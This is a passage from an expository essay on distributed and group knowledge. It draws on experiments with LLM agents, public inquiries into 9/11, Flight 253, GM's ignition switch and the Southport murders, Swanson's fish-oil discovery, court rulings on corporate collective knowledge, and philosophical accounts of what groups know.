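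In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) turned the problem of the matching bits into an experiment. One agent has an order's specifications, including the connector type, and another has those of the delivered product. When Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-E4B-it agents exchanged only their probabilities that the order and product were compatible, each model got 44 of 60 cases right. When they exchanged the specifications, they got all 60 right. The Qwen agents had stated their probabilities exactly, so the information was lost because they shared only probabilities, as the theory predicts.

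In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent has a table of error codes and another needs a single entry. With messages limited to 64 tokens (short pieces of text), both Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly if the second agent first said which code it needed. If the first agent had to send entries without knowing the code, they got 74 right. Writing the table more compactly removed this difference for tables of up to 64 entries. With 1,024 entries and a larger message limit, the first agent still conveyed the whole table, but Qwen3.5-27B picked the right entry in 22 of 25 cases. It got all 25 right when it had more room to reason.

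## Case records: public inquiries and published science

Experimenters decide in advance who knows what. Inquiries into disasters have to reconstruct it from cables, emails and testimony, but they can cover organisations with thousands of members, most of whom have never met. They often end with the complaint that nobody "connected the dots". This phrase runs together three situations that the knowledge operators keep apart:

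- D without S: the members' facts together imply φ, but no member knows φ. Someone has to combine the facts.
- S without the decision-maker: a member knows φ, but the person who could act on it doesn't. The member has to tell the right person.
- E without C: everyone concerned knows φ, but they don't know that the others know it. Each may assume that someone else is dealing with it.

The diagnosis depends on which fact φ is and who counts as a member, so a single disaster can involve all three.

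### The September 11 attacks

In January 2000 the CIA followed Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the al-Qaeda members who would hijack four American airliners on 11 September 2001, to a meeting of suspected terrorists in Kuala Lumpur. It learned that he had a US visa but lost him in Bangkok. In March it received a cable reporting that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi, another of the future hijackers, had flown to Los Angeles. Several officers opened the cable, but none acted on it. The CIA did not tell the FBI about either man's travel or put them on the State Department's watchlist.

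*The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, describes in detail how the FBI missed a later chance to find out. On 11 June 2001, CIA and FBI analysts, including two whom the Commission calls "Dave" and "Jane", met FBI agents in New York who were investigating al-Qaeda's bombing of the warship USS Cole in Yemen.

| Who | What they knew |
|---|---|
| "Dave", a CIA analyst | Mihdhar had a US visa and had named New York as his destination. Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. A source had placed Mihdhar with Khallad, who helped direct the Cole bombing. |
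| "Jane", an FBI analyst | Intelligence reports linked Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East. |
| The New York agents | They had come across the same facility while investigating al-Qaeda's bombings of two US embassies in 1998. |

Nobody at the meeting knew all of this, but Dave alone knew enough to start a search. Jane showed the agents some photographs from Kuala Lumpur, and they asked why anyone had been following these people. She did not mention the intelligence reports, because notices on them barred her from sharing them with criminal investigators without permission. Dave later explained that he stayed silent because CIA analysts had no authority to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. Jane took his silence to mean that he had no answers. Two days later Mihdhar obtained a new visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

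An FBI analyst whom the Commission calls "Mary" put the facts together after a CIA colleague asked her to reread the Kuala Lumpur cables in her free time. On 22 August, the immigration service told her and Jane that Mihdhar had entered the country in July. Jane marked the request to find him "Routine", which gave the New York office 30 days, and the office assigned it to one agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. An experienced Cole investigator asked to join the search, but Jane told him that "the wall", the rules separating intelligence work from criminal investigations, forbade it.

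She was mistaken. According to the Commission, he could have searched for Mihdhar as part of the existing Cole case, and the National Security Agency had already approved sharing its information with him. John Ashcroft, the attorney general at the time of the attacks, later blamed the failure to share information on Justice Department memoranda from 1995. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the Commission's own staff considered this an oversimplification. In Mihdhar's case, people withheld some facts that the rules allowed them to share because they misunderstood the rules.

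The agencies' habits had a similar effect. In early 2000, the NSA had information in its database that would have revealed Hazmi's full name, but it waited for other agencies to ask. *How to Do It?*, the 9/11 Commission's chapter on reform, criticises the principle that officials should see only what they "need to know". That principle assumes that whoever holds a fact can tell in advance who will need it. Like Charlie in the gossip example, the holder may not know that the fact would be useful to anyone.

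The clearest case of D without S occurred within a single agency, the CIA. In April 2001 it began analysing information about "Mukhtar", who was apparently planning terrorist activities with a senior member of al-Qaeda. In June it learned that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who turned out to be the main planner of the attacks, was recruiting people to travel to the United States. On 28 August a cable reported that Mohammed's nickname was Mukhtar. Together these facts imply that the planner and the recruiter were the same man, but nobody made the connection. The CIA had moved responsibility for Mohammed to a unit that tracked fugitives, and no unit had the job of analysing new information about him.

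Other clues only supported a suspicion. In July an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote a memo suggesting that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. The agent was thinking of bombs on aircraft, not suicide pilots, and no manager at FBI headquarters saw the memo before the attacks. In August agents in Minneapolis began investigating Zacarias Moussaoui, who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. They suspected that he was planning a hijacking, and immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa. Officials at headquarters did not seek an intelligence warrant to search his laptop because they thought there was too little evidence linking him to a foreign power.

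Whether the missing evidence was distributed knowledge depends on who belongs to the group. Ahmed Ressam, a convicted terrorist who was already cooperating with investigators, recognised Moussaoui from training camps in Afghanistan, but the FBI learned this only after the attacks. If Ressam counts as a member, the group had the missing evidence in August. The British government also provided evidence that Moussaoui had attended a camp, but it received this only on 13 September and so could not have shared it in August.

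Even with Ressam included, the government's information did not imply that anyone was about to fly airliners into buildings. It was consistent with Moussaoui acting alone and Mihdhar having come for some other purpose. The agencies therefore had no distributed knowledge of the plot in the strict sense, but they did have distributed knowledge of narrower facts that justified looking for the two men. The Commission claims only that the FBI might have found them with more effort and some luck, and that detaining them could have derailed the plan.

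The summer of 2001 also comes close to a case in which everyone knows something (E) but it is not common knowledge (C). Many senior officials knew that al-Qaeda was planning something big, although most reports pointed to targets overseas. But they were wrong about what the others knew and were doing. Condoleezza Rice, the national security advisor, believed that the FBI had told its 56 field offices to increase surveillance of suspected terrorists, but the FBI could find no record of such an order. Attorney General John Ashcroft assumed that the FBI was doing whatever was necessary. Officials from domestic agencies left a briefing on 5 July believing that they could not send warnings to their field offices, while a White House official remembered asking them to do what they could.

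The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight* contrasts 2001 with December 1999, when Jordanian authorities arrested a group of al-Qaeda members, and a customs officer caught Ressam bringing explosives across the Canadian border. Ressam's arrest dominated television news for a week. As with the father's announcement to the muddy children, people learned from the coverage both what had happened and what others knew. An airport manager who watched the news could assume that the local police had heard it too, whereas most of the warnings in 2001 were secret.

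### A centre for combining intelligence

The Commission thought that poor information sharing was a symptom of a deeper problem, which was that nobody had been in charge of cases like Mihdhar's. It proposed a National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) to combine intelligence from every agency, plan joint operations and follow each case through. It also wanted agencies to be able to search one another's databases. Reports would separate information from its secret sources so that more people could read them, and the network would record who had looked at what. Congress created the NCTC in 2004.

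On 25 December 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to set off a bomb on an airliner approaching Detroit. His father had already warned the US embassy in Abuja about him. Embassy officials recommended putting him on the No Fly List, but staff at CIA headquarters and the NCTC decided there was not enough evidence. They entered his name in a general database that did not stop anyone from flying.

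The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) lists 14 points of failure. In some cases, information did not reach people who needed it. The CIA did not circulate key information until after the attempt, and a wrongly configured computer profile prevented an FBI analyst from reading reports in the FBI's own systems. Other failures came from inadequate searches. A consular officer in Abuja missed Abdulmutallab's visa, which a search allowing for different spellings would probably have found, and a CIA office searched for his name too narrowly. Some reports only partly identified him, and the NSA's policy was not to nominate people for watchlists on that basis.

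Committee members Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr pointed out in their additional views that the CIA and the NCTC both had access to all the relevant reports. Halpern and Moses describe processors that know everything in their common memory, but the NCTC's analysts had to search several databases separately and remember what they had read. The watchlist office did no research beyond the information it received, so it judged the father's warning without the reports that would have strengthened it.

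The NCTC also did not accept the role for which Congress had created it. It told the committee that no organisation had sole responsibility for connecting related pieces of intelligence, and it followed only the most serious threats. Analysts there and elsewhere were concentrating on attacks that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen might carry out inside Yemen. The director of national intelligence, Dennis Blair, testified that the agencies had shared their intelligence this time but had failed to understand it. Chambliss and Burr disagreed, because they saw some of the same faults as in 2001. The evidence partly supports both views, since Blair's description fits the CIA and NCTC analysts but not the FBI analyst who could not open the files.

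The committee recommended that the CIA circulate counterterrorism reports within two days, that the NCTC accept nominations based on partial identities, and that analysts get better tools for linking reports. It also wanted to widen access to some information, though a separate review panel disagreed. Wider access has risks. In 2010 the army analyst Chelsea Manning copied about 250,000 State Department cables from a shared government network and gave them to WikiLeaks. The department temporarily took its cables off the network in response.

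### General Motors' ignition switch

In 2014 General Motors (GM) recalled about 2.6 million small cars because of a faulty ignition switch. The key turned so easily that a knee or a heavy key ring could knock it from "Run" to "Accessory" while the car was moving. This switched off the engine and, shortly afterwards, the airbags. GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why the recall had taken so long. Insurance Journal (2014) describes his report as a record of 11 years of missteps over a fault linked to at least 13 deaths. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

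| Fact | Who held it |
|---|---|
| The switch turned more easily than GM's specification allowed. | The engineer responsible for it, and the supplier |
| The key could slip out of Run on the road and stall the car. | Engineers and committees dealing with complaints about stalling |
| The airbags do not work unless the switch is in Run. | Engineers who knew the airbag system |
| Airbags had failed to inflate in a series of crashes. | Crash investigators and company lawyers |
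| A stronger switch had replaced the original in later cars. | The engineer responsible for it, and the supplier |

The second and third facts alone imply that a driver can crash without working airbags, because the key can slip out of Run on the road and the airbags work only in Run. This is distributed knowledge in the strict sense, unlike the suspicions about Moussaoui. The engineers who dealt with stalling did not realise that the airbags would fail too. They treated stalling as an inconvenience, since drivers could still steer and brake, and rejected several possible repairs as too expensive.

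One of the GM committees that considered changes to the switch deliberately included engineers from different parts of the vehicle, who were supposed to notice when a problem in one part affected another (Valukas (2014), in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*). As with the experts in hidden-profile experiments, bringing the right people together was not enough. NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) quotes Valukas's remark that the switch "passed through an astonishing number of committees" without any identifiable decision-maker.

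In 2006 the GM engineer responsible for the ignition switch approved a stronger version but kept the old part number, so GM's records did not distinguish the two. Investigators later noticed that airbags failed to inflate in older cars but not in newer ones. Because the records showed the same switch in both, they looked for another cause.

Outsiders put the facts together first. In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal crash linked the position of the ignition switch to the failure of the airbags, partly from a bulletin GM had sent to dealers. GM had a copy of his report, but its investigators did not use it. In 2013 an engineer working for a dead driver's family took apart an old switch and a new one and found that their internal parts differed. GM announced the first recall in February 2014.

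In a 2015 agreement with prosecutors, GM admitted that some of its staff had known since about the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable the airbags. By then the company's problem was no longer D without S, where the group holds a fact that no single member knows. Valukas had found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up. In its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, the Center for Auto Safety objected that he had ignored 2,004 death and injury claims that GM had reported to the regulator, and had interviewed nobody about the original choice of switch in 2001. This objection has some weight because GM commissioned the inquiry. If more people knew of the danger earlier than Valukas found, ignorance explains less of the delay.

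The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 is a contrasting case, because the people who understood the danger warned of it beforehand. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, said that cold weather could stop the rubber seals from working and recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C). Their managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the recommendation. According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, the senior officials who approved the launch never heard about the recommendation. The engineers needed a way to reach those officials. Better pooling among themselves would have changed nothing, since they already agreed.

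### The Southport Inquiry

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old murdered three girls at a children's dance class in Southport, in the north of England, and injured many other people. The Southport Inquiry (2026) calls him AR. In its first phase, it examined what schools, police forces, health services, social workers and Prevent, the government's programme for people at risk of being drawn into terrorism, had known about him. Some of the information that did not reach others is listed below.

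| Information | Who held it | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| AR called the 2017 bombing of the Manchester Arena a "good battle" (June 2019). | Range High School | The school passed it on six months later, and other agencies did not record it properly. |
| He searched for disturbing material on a school computer (November 2019). | The Acorns School | Neither Prevent nor Merseyside Police received the search record before the attack. |
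| He seriously assaulted his father (January 2021). | Two services that worked with Lancashire County Council | They did not tell other agencies, and by August the council's own social workers had lost sight of it. |
| He expressed worrying political views (October 2021). | The council's family support service | It told no outside agency. |
| The Acorns School sent his records to his next school (March 2022). | Presfield High School | Nobody there opened them until after the attack. |

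The assault on his father shows how a group can lose distributed knowledge. The logic assumes that members remember what they have learned, but when staff leave, close a case or shorten a summary, the group's combined information may no longer imply facts it once did.

The Inquiry's most striking example is from 17 March 2022, when police found AR on a bus with a knife. He said he had wanted to stab someone and had thought about using poison. The two officers who dealt with him were still in their probationary period and knew very little about his past. In December 2019 he had gone to his former school with weapons, intending to kill one pupil, and had attacked another with a hockey stick. The Inquiry concludes that if the agencies had understood this history, the police would have arrested him and probably searched his home, where they would have found the seeds he had bought to make the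 poison ricin.

The Inquiry gave less weight to poor information sharing than to the fact that no agency accepted responsibility for the danger AR posed to others. Lancashire Constabulary considered its work done once it had referred him to another body, and it did not routinely hear what happened next. Each agency could see that others were involved, which made it easier to close its own case. Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood made the same point in *The Southport Inquiry*, her statement to Parliament, saying that no one owned the failure because everyone shared it.

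Several people also misjudged or withheld important facts that they knew. Agencies tended to excuse AR's violence as a result of autism, although the Inquiry stresses that autism in general is not associated with violence. In the week before the attack, his parents learned that he was collecting deadly weapons and still intended to attack people. They told nobody because they feared that the authorities would take him away, so a shared database would not have contained this information.

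The Inquiry recommends that a single agency or structure monitor children who present a high risk of serious harm, and that all services use the same method to assess the risk. Its second phase, due to report in spring 2027, will consider what form this should take. The NCTC's record suggests that creating a responsible body is not enough, because its staff must also accept the responsibility and have time to read what they receive.

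### Connections between published papers

Secrecy and rivalry between agencies matter much less in published science, where anyone with access to a library can read the facts. This makes published science a good place to study how information can remain unused only because nobody reads the relevant publications together. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, gave the best-known example in *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986).

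In Raynaud's syndrome, cold or stress narrows small blood vessels in the fingers and toes, cutting off much of their blood supply. Researchers had reported that patients often had unusually thick blood and platelets that clumped easily. Other researchers, many of them interested in heart disease, had reported that fish oil makes blood less thick, reduces clumping and relaxes blood vessels. Swanson noticed that the two sets of papers almost never cited each other, and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

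Swanson developed this kind of search into a method, now called the ABC model. A researcher starts with a disease, C, and collects terms, B, that often appear in papers about it, such as "blood viscosity". The researcher then searches the literature on each B term for substances, A, that affect it, and discards any that papers on the disease already discuss. Someone still has to read the remaining papers to judge whether a connection makes sense. In 1988 Swanson used such searches to find 11 indirect links between magnesium deficiency and migraine. He and Neil Smalheiser later wrote a program, Arrowsmith, that automates part of the work.

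In a controlled trial in 1989, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah gave 32 patients fish oil or olive oil for 12 weeks and exposed their hands to cold. Fish oil delayed attacks in patients who had Raynaud's on its own, but not in those whose symptoms resulted from another disease. The trial was small, but it supported Swanson's prediction for patients with Raynaud's alone.

The papers did not imply that fish oil would work, though his discovery is often cited as a case of distributed knowledge. Thick blood might have been a result of Raynaud's rather than a cause, or the effect of fish oil might have been too weak to matter. By the logical definition, the facts about blood were distributed knowledge across the two literatures, but there were only grounds for a guess about the treatment until the trial provided the missing evidence.

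Language models have made searches of this kind much easier. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than a thousand problems posed by Paul Erdős. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke used thousands of queries to GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to find published solutions to ten problems the site listed as open. An OpenAI executive announced that the model had solved them. Bloom called this a misrepresentation, because "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution.

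In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng and colleagues used Google's Gemini to examine 700 problems that the site listed as open. They settled 13, eight by finding existing solutions and five with proofs that appeared to be new. They concluded that these problems had remained open because they were obscure rather than difficult. They also warned that a model may reproduce a proof from its training data without identifying its source, so a result that looks new may need another literature search.

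The existing solutions to Erdős problems reveal a different kind of failure from Swanson's discovery. A complete answer was already in a single paper, so its author knew the result, even if they had never heard of the problem, but Bloom, who maintained the list, did not know it. This is a case of S in which the decision-maker is not among those who know, and a good search is enough to correct it. Swanson had to combine papers by different people and propose something that none of them had written.

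Newer AI systems attempt this too. In 2025 Google's AI co-scientist suggested that certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria by acquiring tails from different viruses. The microbiologist José Penadés and his colleagues had already reached the same conclusion in unpublished experiments. He told *New Scientist* that everything the system needed was already in print, but in separate pieces. One of them, a 2023 paper by his own team, contained much of the answer. *Robin* (Ghareeb and colleagues, 2025) describes a more independent test, in which an AI system searched the literature and proposed ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, as a treatment for a common cause of blindness. In laboratory tests, the drug helped retinal cells clear away debris, but this does not show that it would help patients.

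### The problem of hindsight

It is easy to see which facts mattered once the outcome is known. The 9/11 Commission quotes Roberta Wohlstetter's study of the attack on Pearl Harbor on this point: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear". Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House in 2001, estimated that officials had received tens of thousands of warnings about terrorism, and probably hundreds of thousands. A set of 100,000 reports contains about five billion pairs, and analysts at the time had to look for the pair that mattered without knowing the outcome, as an inquiry does. The Senate committee also acknowledged that the reports on Abdulmutallab were among thousands of others, and that officials considered other threats more urgent.

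Inquiries also investigate a biased sample of cases. Governments set them up after disasters, but rarely after officials pool their facts and prevent one, or after similar clues turn out to mean nothing. If investigators found an unread warning before nine disasters out of ten, this would be evidence that unread warnings contribute to disasters only if they were less common in organisations where nothing went wrong. The Southport Inquiry has the same difficulty, because studying one attack cannot show how many other children with similar records never hurt anyone.

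The Commission's comparison between 1999 and 2001 partly answers this objection, because it includes a period when agencies shared information and no attack took place. But the two periods differed in other ways. Fears about computer failures at the turn of the millennium had already put officials on alert, and an alert customs officer caught Ressam, whose arrest then created publicity. The comparison shows that the government could share information widely, but not how much difference the sharing made.

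The hindsight objection is weaker when someone saw the connection before the outcome was known. The Wisconsin trooper linked the switch to the airbags seven years before the recall, and Swanson proposed fish oil three years before the trial. In August 2001 a supervisor in Minneapolis told headquarters that he was trying to stop someone from "taking a plane and crashing into the World Trade Center". His remark is harder to interpret than the trooper's finding, because he was guessing at Moussaoui's plan and nobody has counted the equally alarming guesses that proved wrong.

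One can also judge how an organisation handles information without knowing how a case ends. Dave had answers to questions that the agents were asking in front of him, and AR's new school should have opened his file, regardless of what Mihdhar was planning or what AR went on to do. To find out how much such lapses matter, an inquiry could take a random sample of old leads, including those that came to nothing, and count how often someone had a relevant fact and did not pass it on.

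## Whether a group knows what its members jointly hold

Many laws punish people only if they knew some fact. When the defendant is a company, its staff may have distributed knowledge of the fact although no employee knows it, and a court must then decide whether the company knew. Philosophers disagree about the same question, partly over whether distributed knowledge is something a group has or only something it could obtain.

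### A bank and its tellers

The best-known American ruling is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston. Banks had to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 within 15 days. Wilfully failing to do so was a felony if it was part of a pattern involving more than $100,000 in a year. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer, James McDonough, handed a teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received a single cash sum of more than $10,000. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

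The prosecution had to prove that the bank knew about its duty to report. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's "knowledge is the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees". Under this instruction, if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. In effect, she told the jury to treat the staff's distributed knowledge as the bank's knowledge, provided the employees had learned the facts in the course of their work.

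The bank objected that the instruction invited the jury to convict it merely for poor internal communications. The appeals court upheld the instruction and called it "not only proper but necessary". Large companies divide their operations into small parts, which also divides what their employees know. The judges thought that a company should not escape liability just because no single employee understood the whole.

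Besides knowledge, however, the jury had to find that an employee had wilfully failed to file a report, or that the bank was flagrantly indifferent to its duties, to convict the bank. There was also evidence that individual employees had all the required knowledge. A former teller testified that one head teller knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable but once chose not to report them because he was "a good customer". Yet the jury convicted only the bank, acquitting McDonough and clearing both head tellers of aiding the offence. The jury gave no reasons for its verdict, which may have rested on the staff's combined knowledge or on the bank's indifference.

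### Innocent fragments

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in a civil case, *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010). The company, SAIC, was advising the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on rules for recycling radioactive materials. It had promised to avoid conflicts of interest, but it also worked for companies involved in recycling such materials from a government site in Tennessee. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which penalises contractors who knowingly submit false claims for payment.

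The trial judge told the jury to treat the employees' knowledge as if it were "added together and combined into one collective pool of information". If the pool gave a "reasonably complete picture" of the false claims, the jury could find that SAIC had acted knowingly. The jury found against SAIC, and the judgment came to about $6.5 million, including penalties and tripled damages.

The appeals court ordered a new trial on the fraud claims and left in place only $78 for breach of contract. It objected, quoting an earlier ruling, to "piecing together scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" held by officials who might never have been in contact. The instruction allowed the jury to treat an honest failure of communication as fraud, because jurors could find SAIC liable even if nobody there knew about both the Commission's contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable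 steps to look for conflicts.

The judges gave two reasons for not following the Boston court. The bank's conviction had also depended on the wrongful intent of particular employees, and the False Claims Act already deals with divided knowledge, because its definition of "knowingly" covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. A contractor whose structure keeps inconvenient facts separate can still be liable, but the government must show that the contractor was at least reckless.

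A "reasonably complete picture" is a looser standard than distributed knowledge, since it may leave open that nothing was wrong. But the court's objection applies to distributed knowledge too. If one employee knows the terms of a contract and another knows the client list, the two facts together may imply a conflict of interest even though neither employee is to blame.

The law firm Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) reports that some courts have endorsed the collective knowledge doctrine since 1987 but that acceptance is far from universal, particularly in civil cases. In August 2016 a jury convicted the utility PG&E of five violations of pipeline safety law and of obstructing the investigation into a fatal gas explosion near San Francisco. Law Journal Newsletters' *In the Courts* (2016) describes the conviction as based on corporate collective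 knowledge, but a jury's verdict does not bind other courts.

Courts decide whether the law should treat a company as if it knew something. There may be good reasons to do so even when the company did not know it in any ordinary sense, so these rulings cannot show what groups know.

### Counting members who know

The simplest philosophical answer is that "the group knows" is shorthand for "its members know". Anthony Quinton argued in 1975 that describing a group's state of mind is an indirect way of describing its members' states of mind. On this view, saying that the working class is determined to resist a law means that all or most workers are. Palermos (2022), in *Collaborative knowledge*, calls such views summative and counts common knowledge as a stricter version. Both versions require members to know the fact individually, so distributed knowledge is not enough for group knowledge.

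A government may know something that only a few ministers know, so counting all the members is too crude. In *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited*, Kallestrup (2022) constructs a better summative view before rejecting it. On this view, a group knows a fact if enough of the members with decision-making authority know it in their role as members, and know that the others know it. The condition about roles distinguishes between groups with the same members. For example, if the same seven students make up a library committee and a squash club, only the committee knows that the library is short of textbooks.

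Kallestrup's main counterexample is a criminal jury. The evidence in court proves beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant is guilty. But every juror has also heard from a usually reliable source that the defendant was at home at the time of the crime. The report is false, and the judge tells the jurors to ignore it because it is hearsay. According to Kallestrup, the jury knows that the defendant is guilty, but no juror does, because each has a good reason for doubt.

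In *Group Knowledge, Questions, and the Division of Epistemic Labour*, Habgood-Coote gives the opposite example, where all the jurors know from hearsay that the defendant is guilty. He says the jury does not know this, because its rules prevent it from acting on hearsay. By the logical definition, the jurors have distributed knowledge of the defendant's guilt, since each of them knows it. If Habgood-Coote is right, a group can fail to know something that every member knows.

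The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that courts exclude hearsay because the other side cannot cross-examine the source, not because it is always bad evidence. The rule may make the verdict lawful without giving the jury any knowledge. This objection is persuasive in Kallestrup's example, where the jury is right only because the source happened to be wrong. If the defendant had been at home, the same rule would have kept the truth from the jury.

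### Aggregate, common and corporate attitudes

The disagreement arises partly because people use the same words for different things. Christian List's *Three Kinds of Collective Attitudes* (2014) distinguishes aggregate, common and corporate attitudes. An aggregate attitude is a summary of individual attitudes, such as the result of an opinion poll. A common attitude is one that all members hold, where it is common knowledge that they all hold it. A corporate attitude, such as the official position of a company or a court, belongs to an organised group as an agent in its own right.

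Distributed knowledge most resembles an aggregate attitude, though it is none of these. An outside observer can work it out from facts about individuals, and it may play no part in the life of the group. Unlike an aggregate attitude, it doesn't depend on how many people know something, since a single member's information can rule out a possible world for the whole group.

Distributed knowledge can become a corporate attitude if the group has a suitable procedure. Habgood-Coote describes one that List proposed in 2005, in which separate subgroups decide on different premises and the group adopts the conclusion. At the food company where Anne and Bill work, one team would decide whether the recipe contains nuts, and another would decide whether nuts require a recall. Without such a procedure, the company could have all the information but no position on the recall.

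On another view, which Palermos traces to Margaret Gilbert, a group believes something when its members openly commit to accepting it together, even if they don't believe it individually. For example, a hiring committee can settle on a candidate who was nobody's first choice. Raimo Tuomela extends this view to knowledge by requiring that the belief be true and that the members also jointly accept reasons for it. Members cannot commit to a fact that none of them has thought of, so most distributed knowledge would not count as group knowledge until they had discussed it.

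### Knowledge that no member has

People often talk as if groups know things that their members don't. They might say that NASA knows how to build a space shuttle, even though the programmer knows nothing about fuel and the chemist knows nothing about software. Habgood-Coote reanalysed a 2014 survey in which Jenkins and colleagues gave 116 people a similar case and asked how far they agreed with three statements, on a scale from 1 to 7. Average agreement was 6.48 for the statement that the group knew how to do the task, 3.10 for the statement that any member did, and 1.68 for the statement that each member did. The survey shows that this way of speaking is natural, but not that it is literally correct.

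Alexander Bird thinks that a group can know a fact even if no living person is aware of it. Hiller and Randall (2022), in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, set out the features that he requires of such a group:

- It produces statements, such as scientific papers.
- It has mechanisms, such as peer review, that make the statements more likely to be true.
- The statements feed into its actions or further inquiries.

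In Bird's example, a scientist called Dr N publishes a discovery in a little-studied field. A few years later, he and everyone who read the paper have died or forgotten it. Then Professor O finds the paper through an index and uses it in her own research. According to Bird, science knew the result all along. Kallestrup replies that science was only in a position to know it. If the only library with a copy had burned down, science would have lost this supposed knowledge even though no scientist had changed.

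On Bird's account, not all distributed knowledge is social knowledge. The account implies that science knew the separate published facts that Swanson later put together, but not the connections between them, which nobody had yet drawn.

Bird first explains social knowledge in terms of access, since scientists can look up a paper when they need it. Near the end of his 2010 article, he says that what matters is that the knowledge can play a role in the group's decisions or other activities. Access is only the usual way of making this possible.

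### Parts of an answer

Habgood-Coote's account begins with members who each know part of an answer. In one of his examples, each member of a rowing club guards one room during a party. Every guest visits at least one room, but no room gets all the guests. The members remember everyone they met, so their combined memories cover every guest, although nobody has seen a full guest list. Habgood-Coote says the club knows who came.

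He represents a question as a partition of the possible worlds, with one cell for each complete answer. If the only possible guests are Ann and Ben, the question "Who came?" has four cells: both came, only Ann came, only Ben came, or neither did. "If Ann came, Ben came" rules out the cell where only Ann came. "Ann came" then leaves only the cell where both did. The definition of distributed knowledge uses the same method of elimination.

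Habgood-Coote acknowledges in a note that his first version may seem to reinvent distributed knowledge. That version also makes group knowledge too easy to acquire. If a NASA employee knows that she left her keys in the fridge, NASA would know this too. By the logical definition, NASA's staff do have distributed knowledge of where the keys are, but it would be odd to say that NASA knows this.

The members of a group can jointly know everything a task requires and still be unable to do it. Suppose a string quartet is preparing to perform a Mozart quartet from memory. The violist and cellist have learned their parts, and the first violinist has learned both violin parts, but the second violinist has not learned his. Together they know every note, but they can't perform the piece because the first violinist can't play both violin parts at once.

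Habgood-Coote therefore adds a requirement about action. A group knows the answer to a question if its members know parts that combine into the answer, and this disposes the group to act on the answer in relevant tasks. He claims these conditions are sufficient for group knowledge, but leaves open whether groups can know things in other ways. The relevant tasks depend on the context. If the quartet wants to make a recording, the first violinist can record the two violin parts separately, so in that context the group does know how to play the piece.

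A group needs the disposition only under normal conditions, when it is working according to its constitution. NASA, for example, still knows how to build a shuttle during a government shutdown. But what counts as normal is often unclear. Habgood-Coote quotes former national security advisor Samuel Berger's remark that before September 11 the FBI "didn't know what it did know". Habgood-Coote takes this to mean that the FBI collectively knew the hijackers were a threat, but could not use that knowledge because it was unaware of having it.

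This example does not fit his own account well. If the FBI's ordinary rules and habits kept the facts apart, the FBI was not disposed to act on them even when it was working normally. The example also isn't distributed knowledge in the strict sense, because the facts supported only a suspicion.

### Structure and purpose

Hiller and Randall hold that a group knows a fact only if its structure is designed to access information of that kind and is functioning properly. The structure can include notebooks, computers and other devices, so a group's knowledge may depend on more than its members' minds.

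In one example, Hiller and Randall describe a thousand people who each memorise a different thousand digits of pi, and a sheet of paper that lists their names in the right order. They say the group knows the first million digits, though no member could ever hold them all in mind. If someone destroyed the paper, the group would lose this knowledge immediately, even if no member noticed.

The logical definition of distributed knowledge cannot capture this example. The digits of pi are the same in every possible world, so each of the perfect reasoners in epistemic logic already knows all of them, without a society or the sheet of paper.

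The purpose of a group matters too. Hiller and Randall accept that science can know a fact from an old paper that everyone has forgotten, because scientists keep journals and indexes so that later researchers can find such facts. They compare this with a clue in an old police record. If officers consult the archive only occasionally and not systematically, the police do not know what the clue says, even though they could find it as easily as a scientist could find the paper.

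### The firm that cannot find its files

A company whose staff cannot find the answer in its files is a useful test for these accounts. Suppose a valve manufacturer has a laboratory report showing that the seals in one type of valve always crack below −30°C. It also has a sales record showing that it supplied these valves for a pipeline where the temperature falls below that every winter. Together these documents imply that the seals will crack. The people who wrote them have left the company, nobody there remembers either document, and the archive's index is so bad that a search would not find them.

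Two variations help separate the accounts. In one, the authors still work at the company and remember their own documents, but have never spoken to each other. In the other, the authors have left, but a computer reliably compares all the files and has stopped further deliveries of the valves to the pipeline, which nobody has noticed yet.

| Account | Lost files | Two employees who have never spoken | Computer that compares the files |
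|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed knowledge | Only if the archive counts as a member | Yes | Only if the archive counts as a member |
| Summative views | No | No | No |
| Bird | No | No | Yes |
| Habgood-Coote | Conditions not met | Conditions not met | Conditions not met |
| Hiller and Randall | No | No | Yes |

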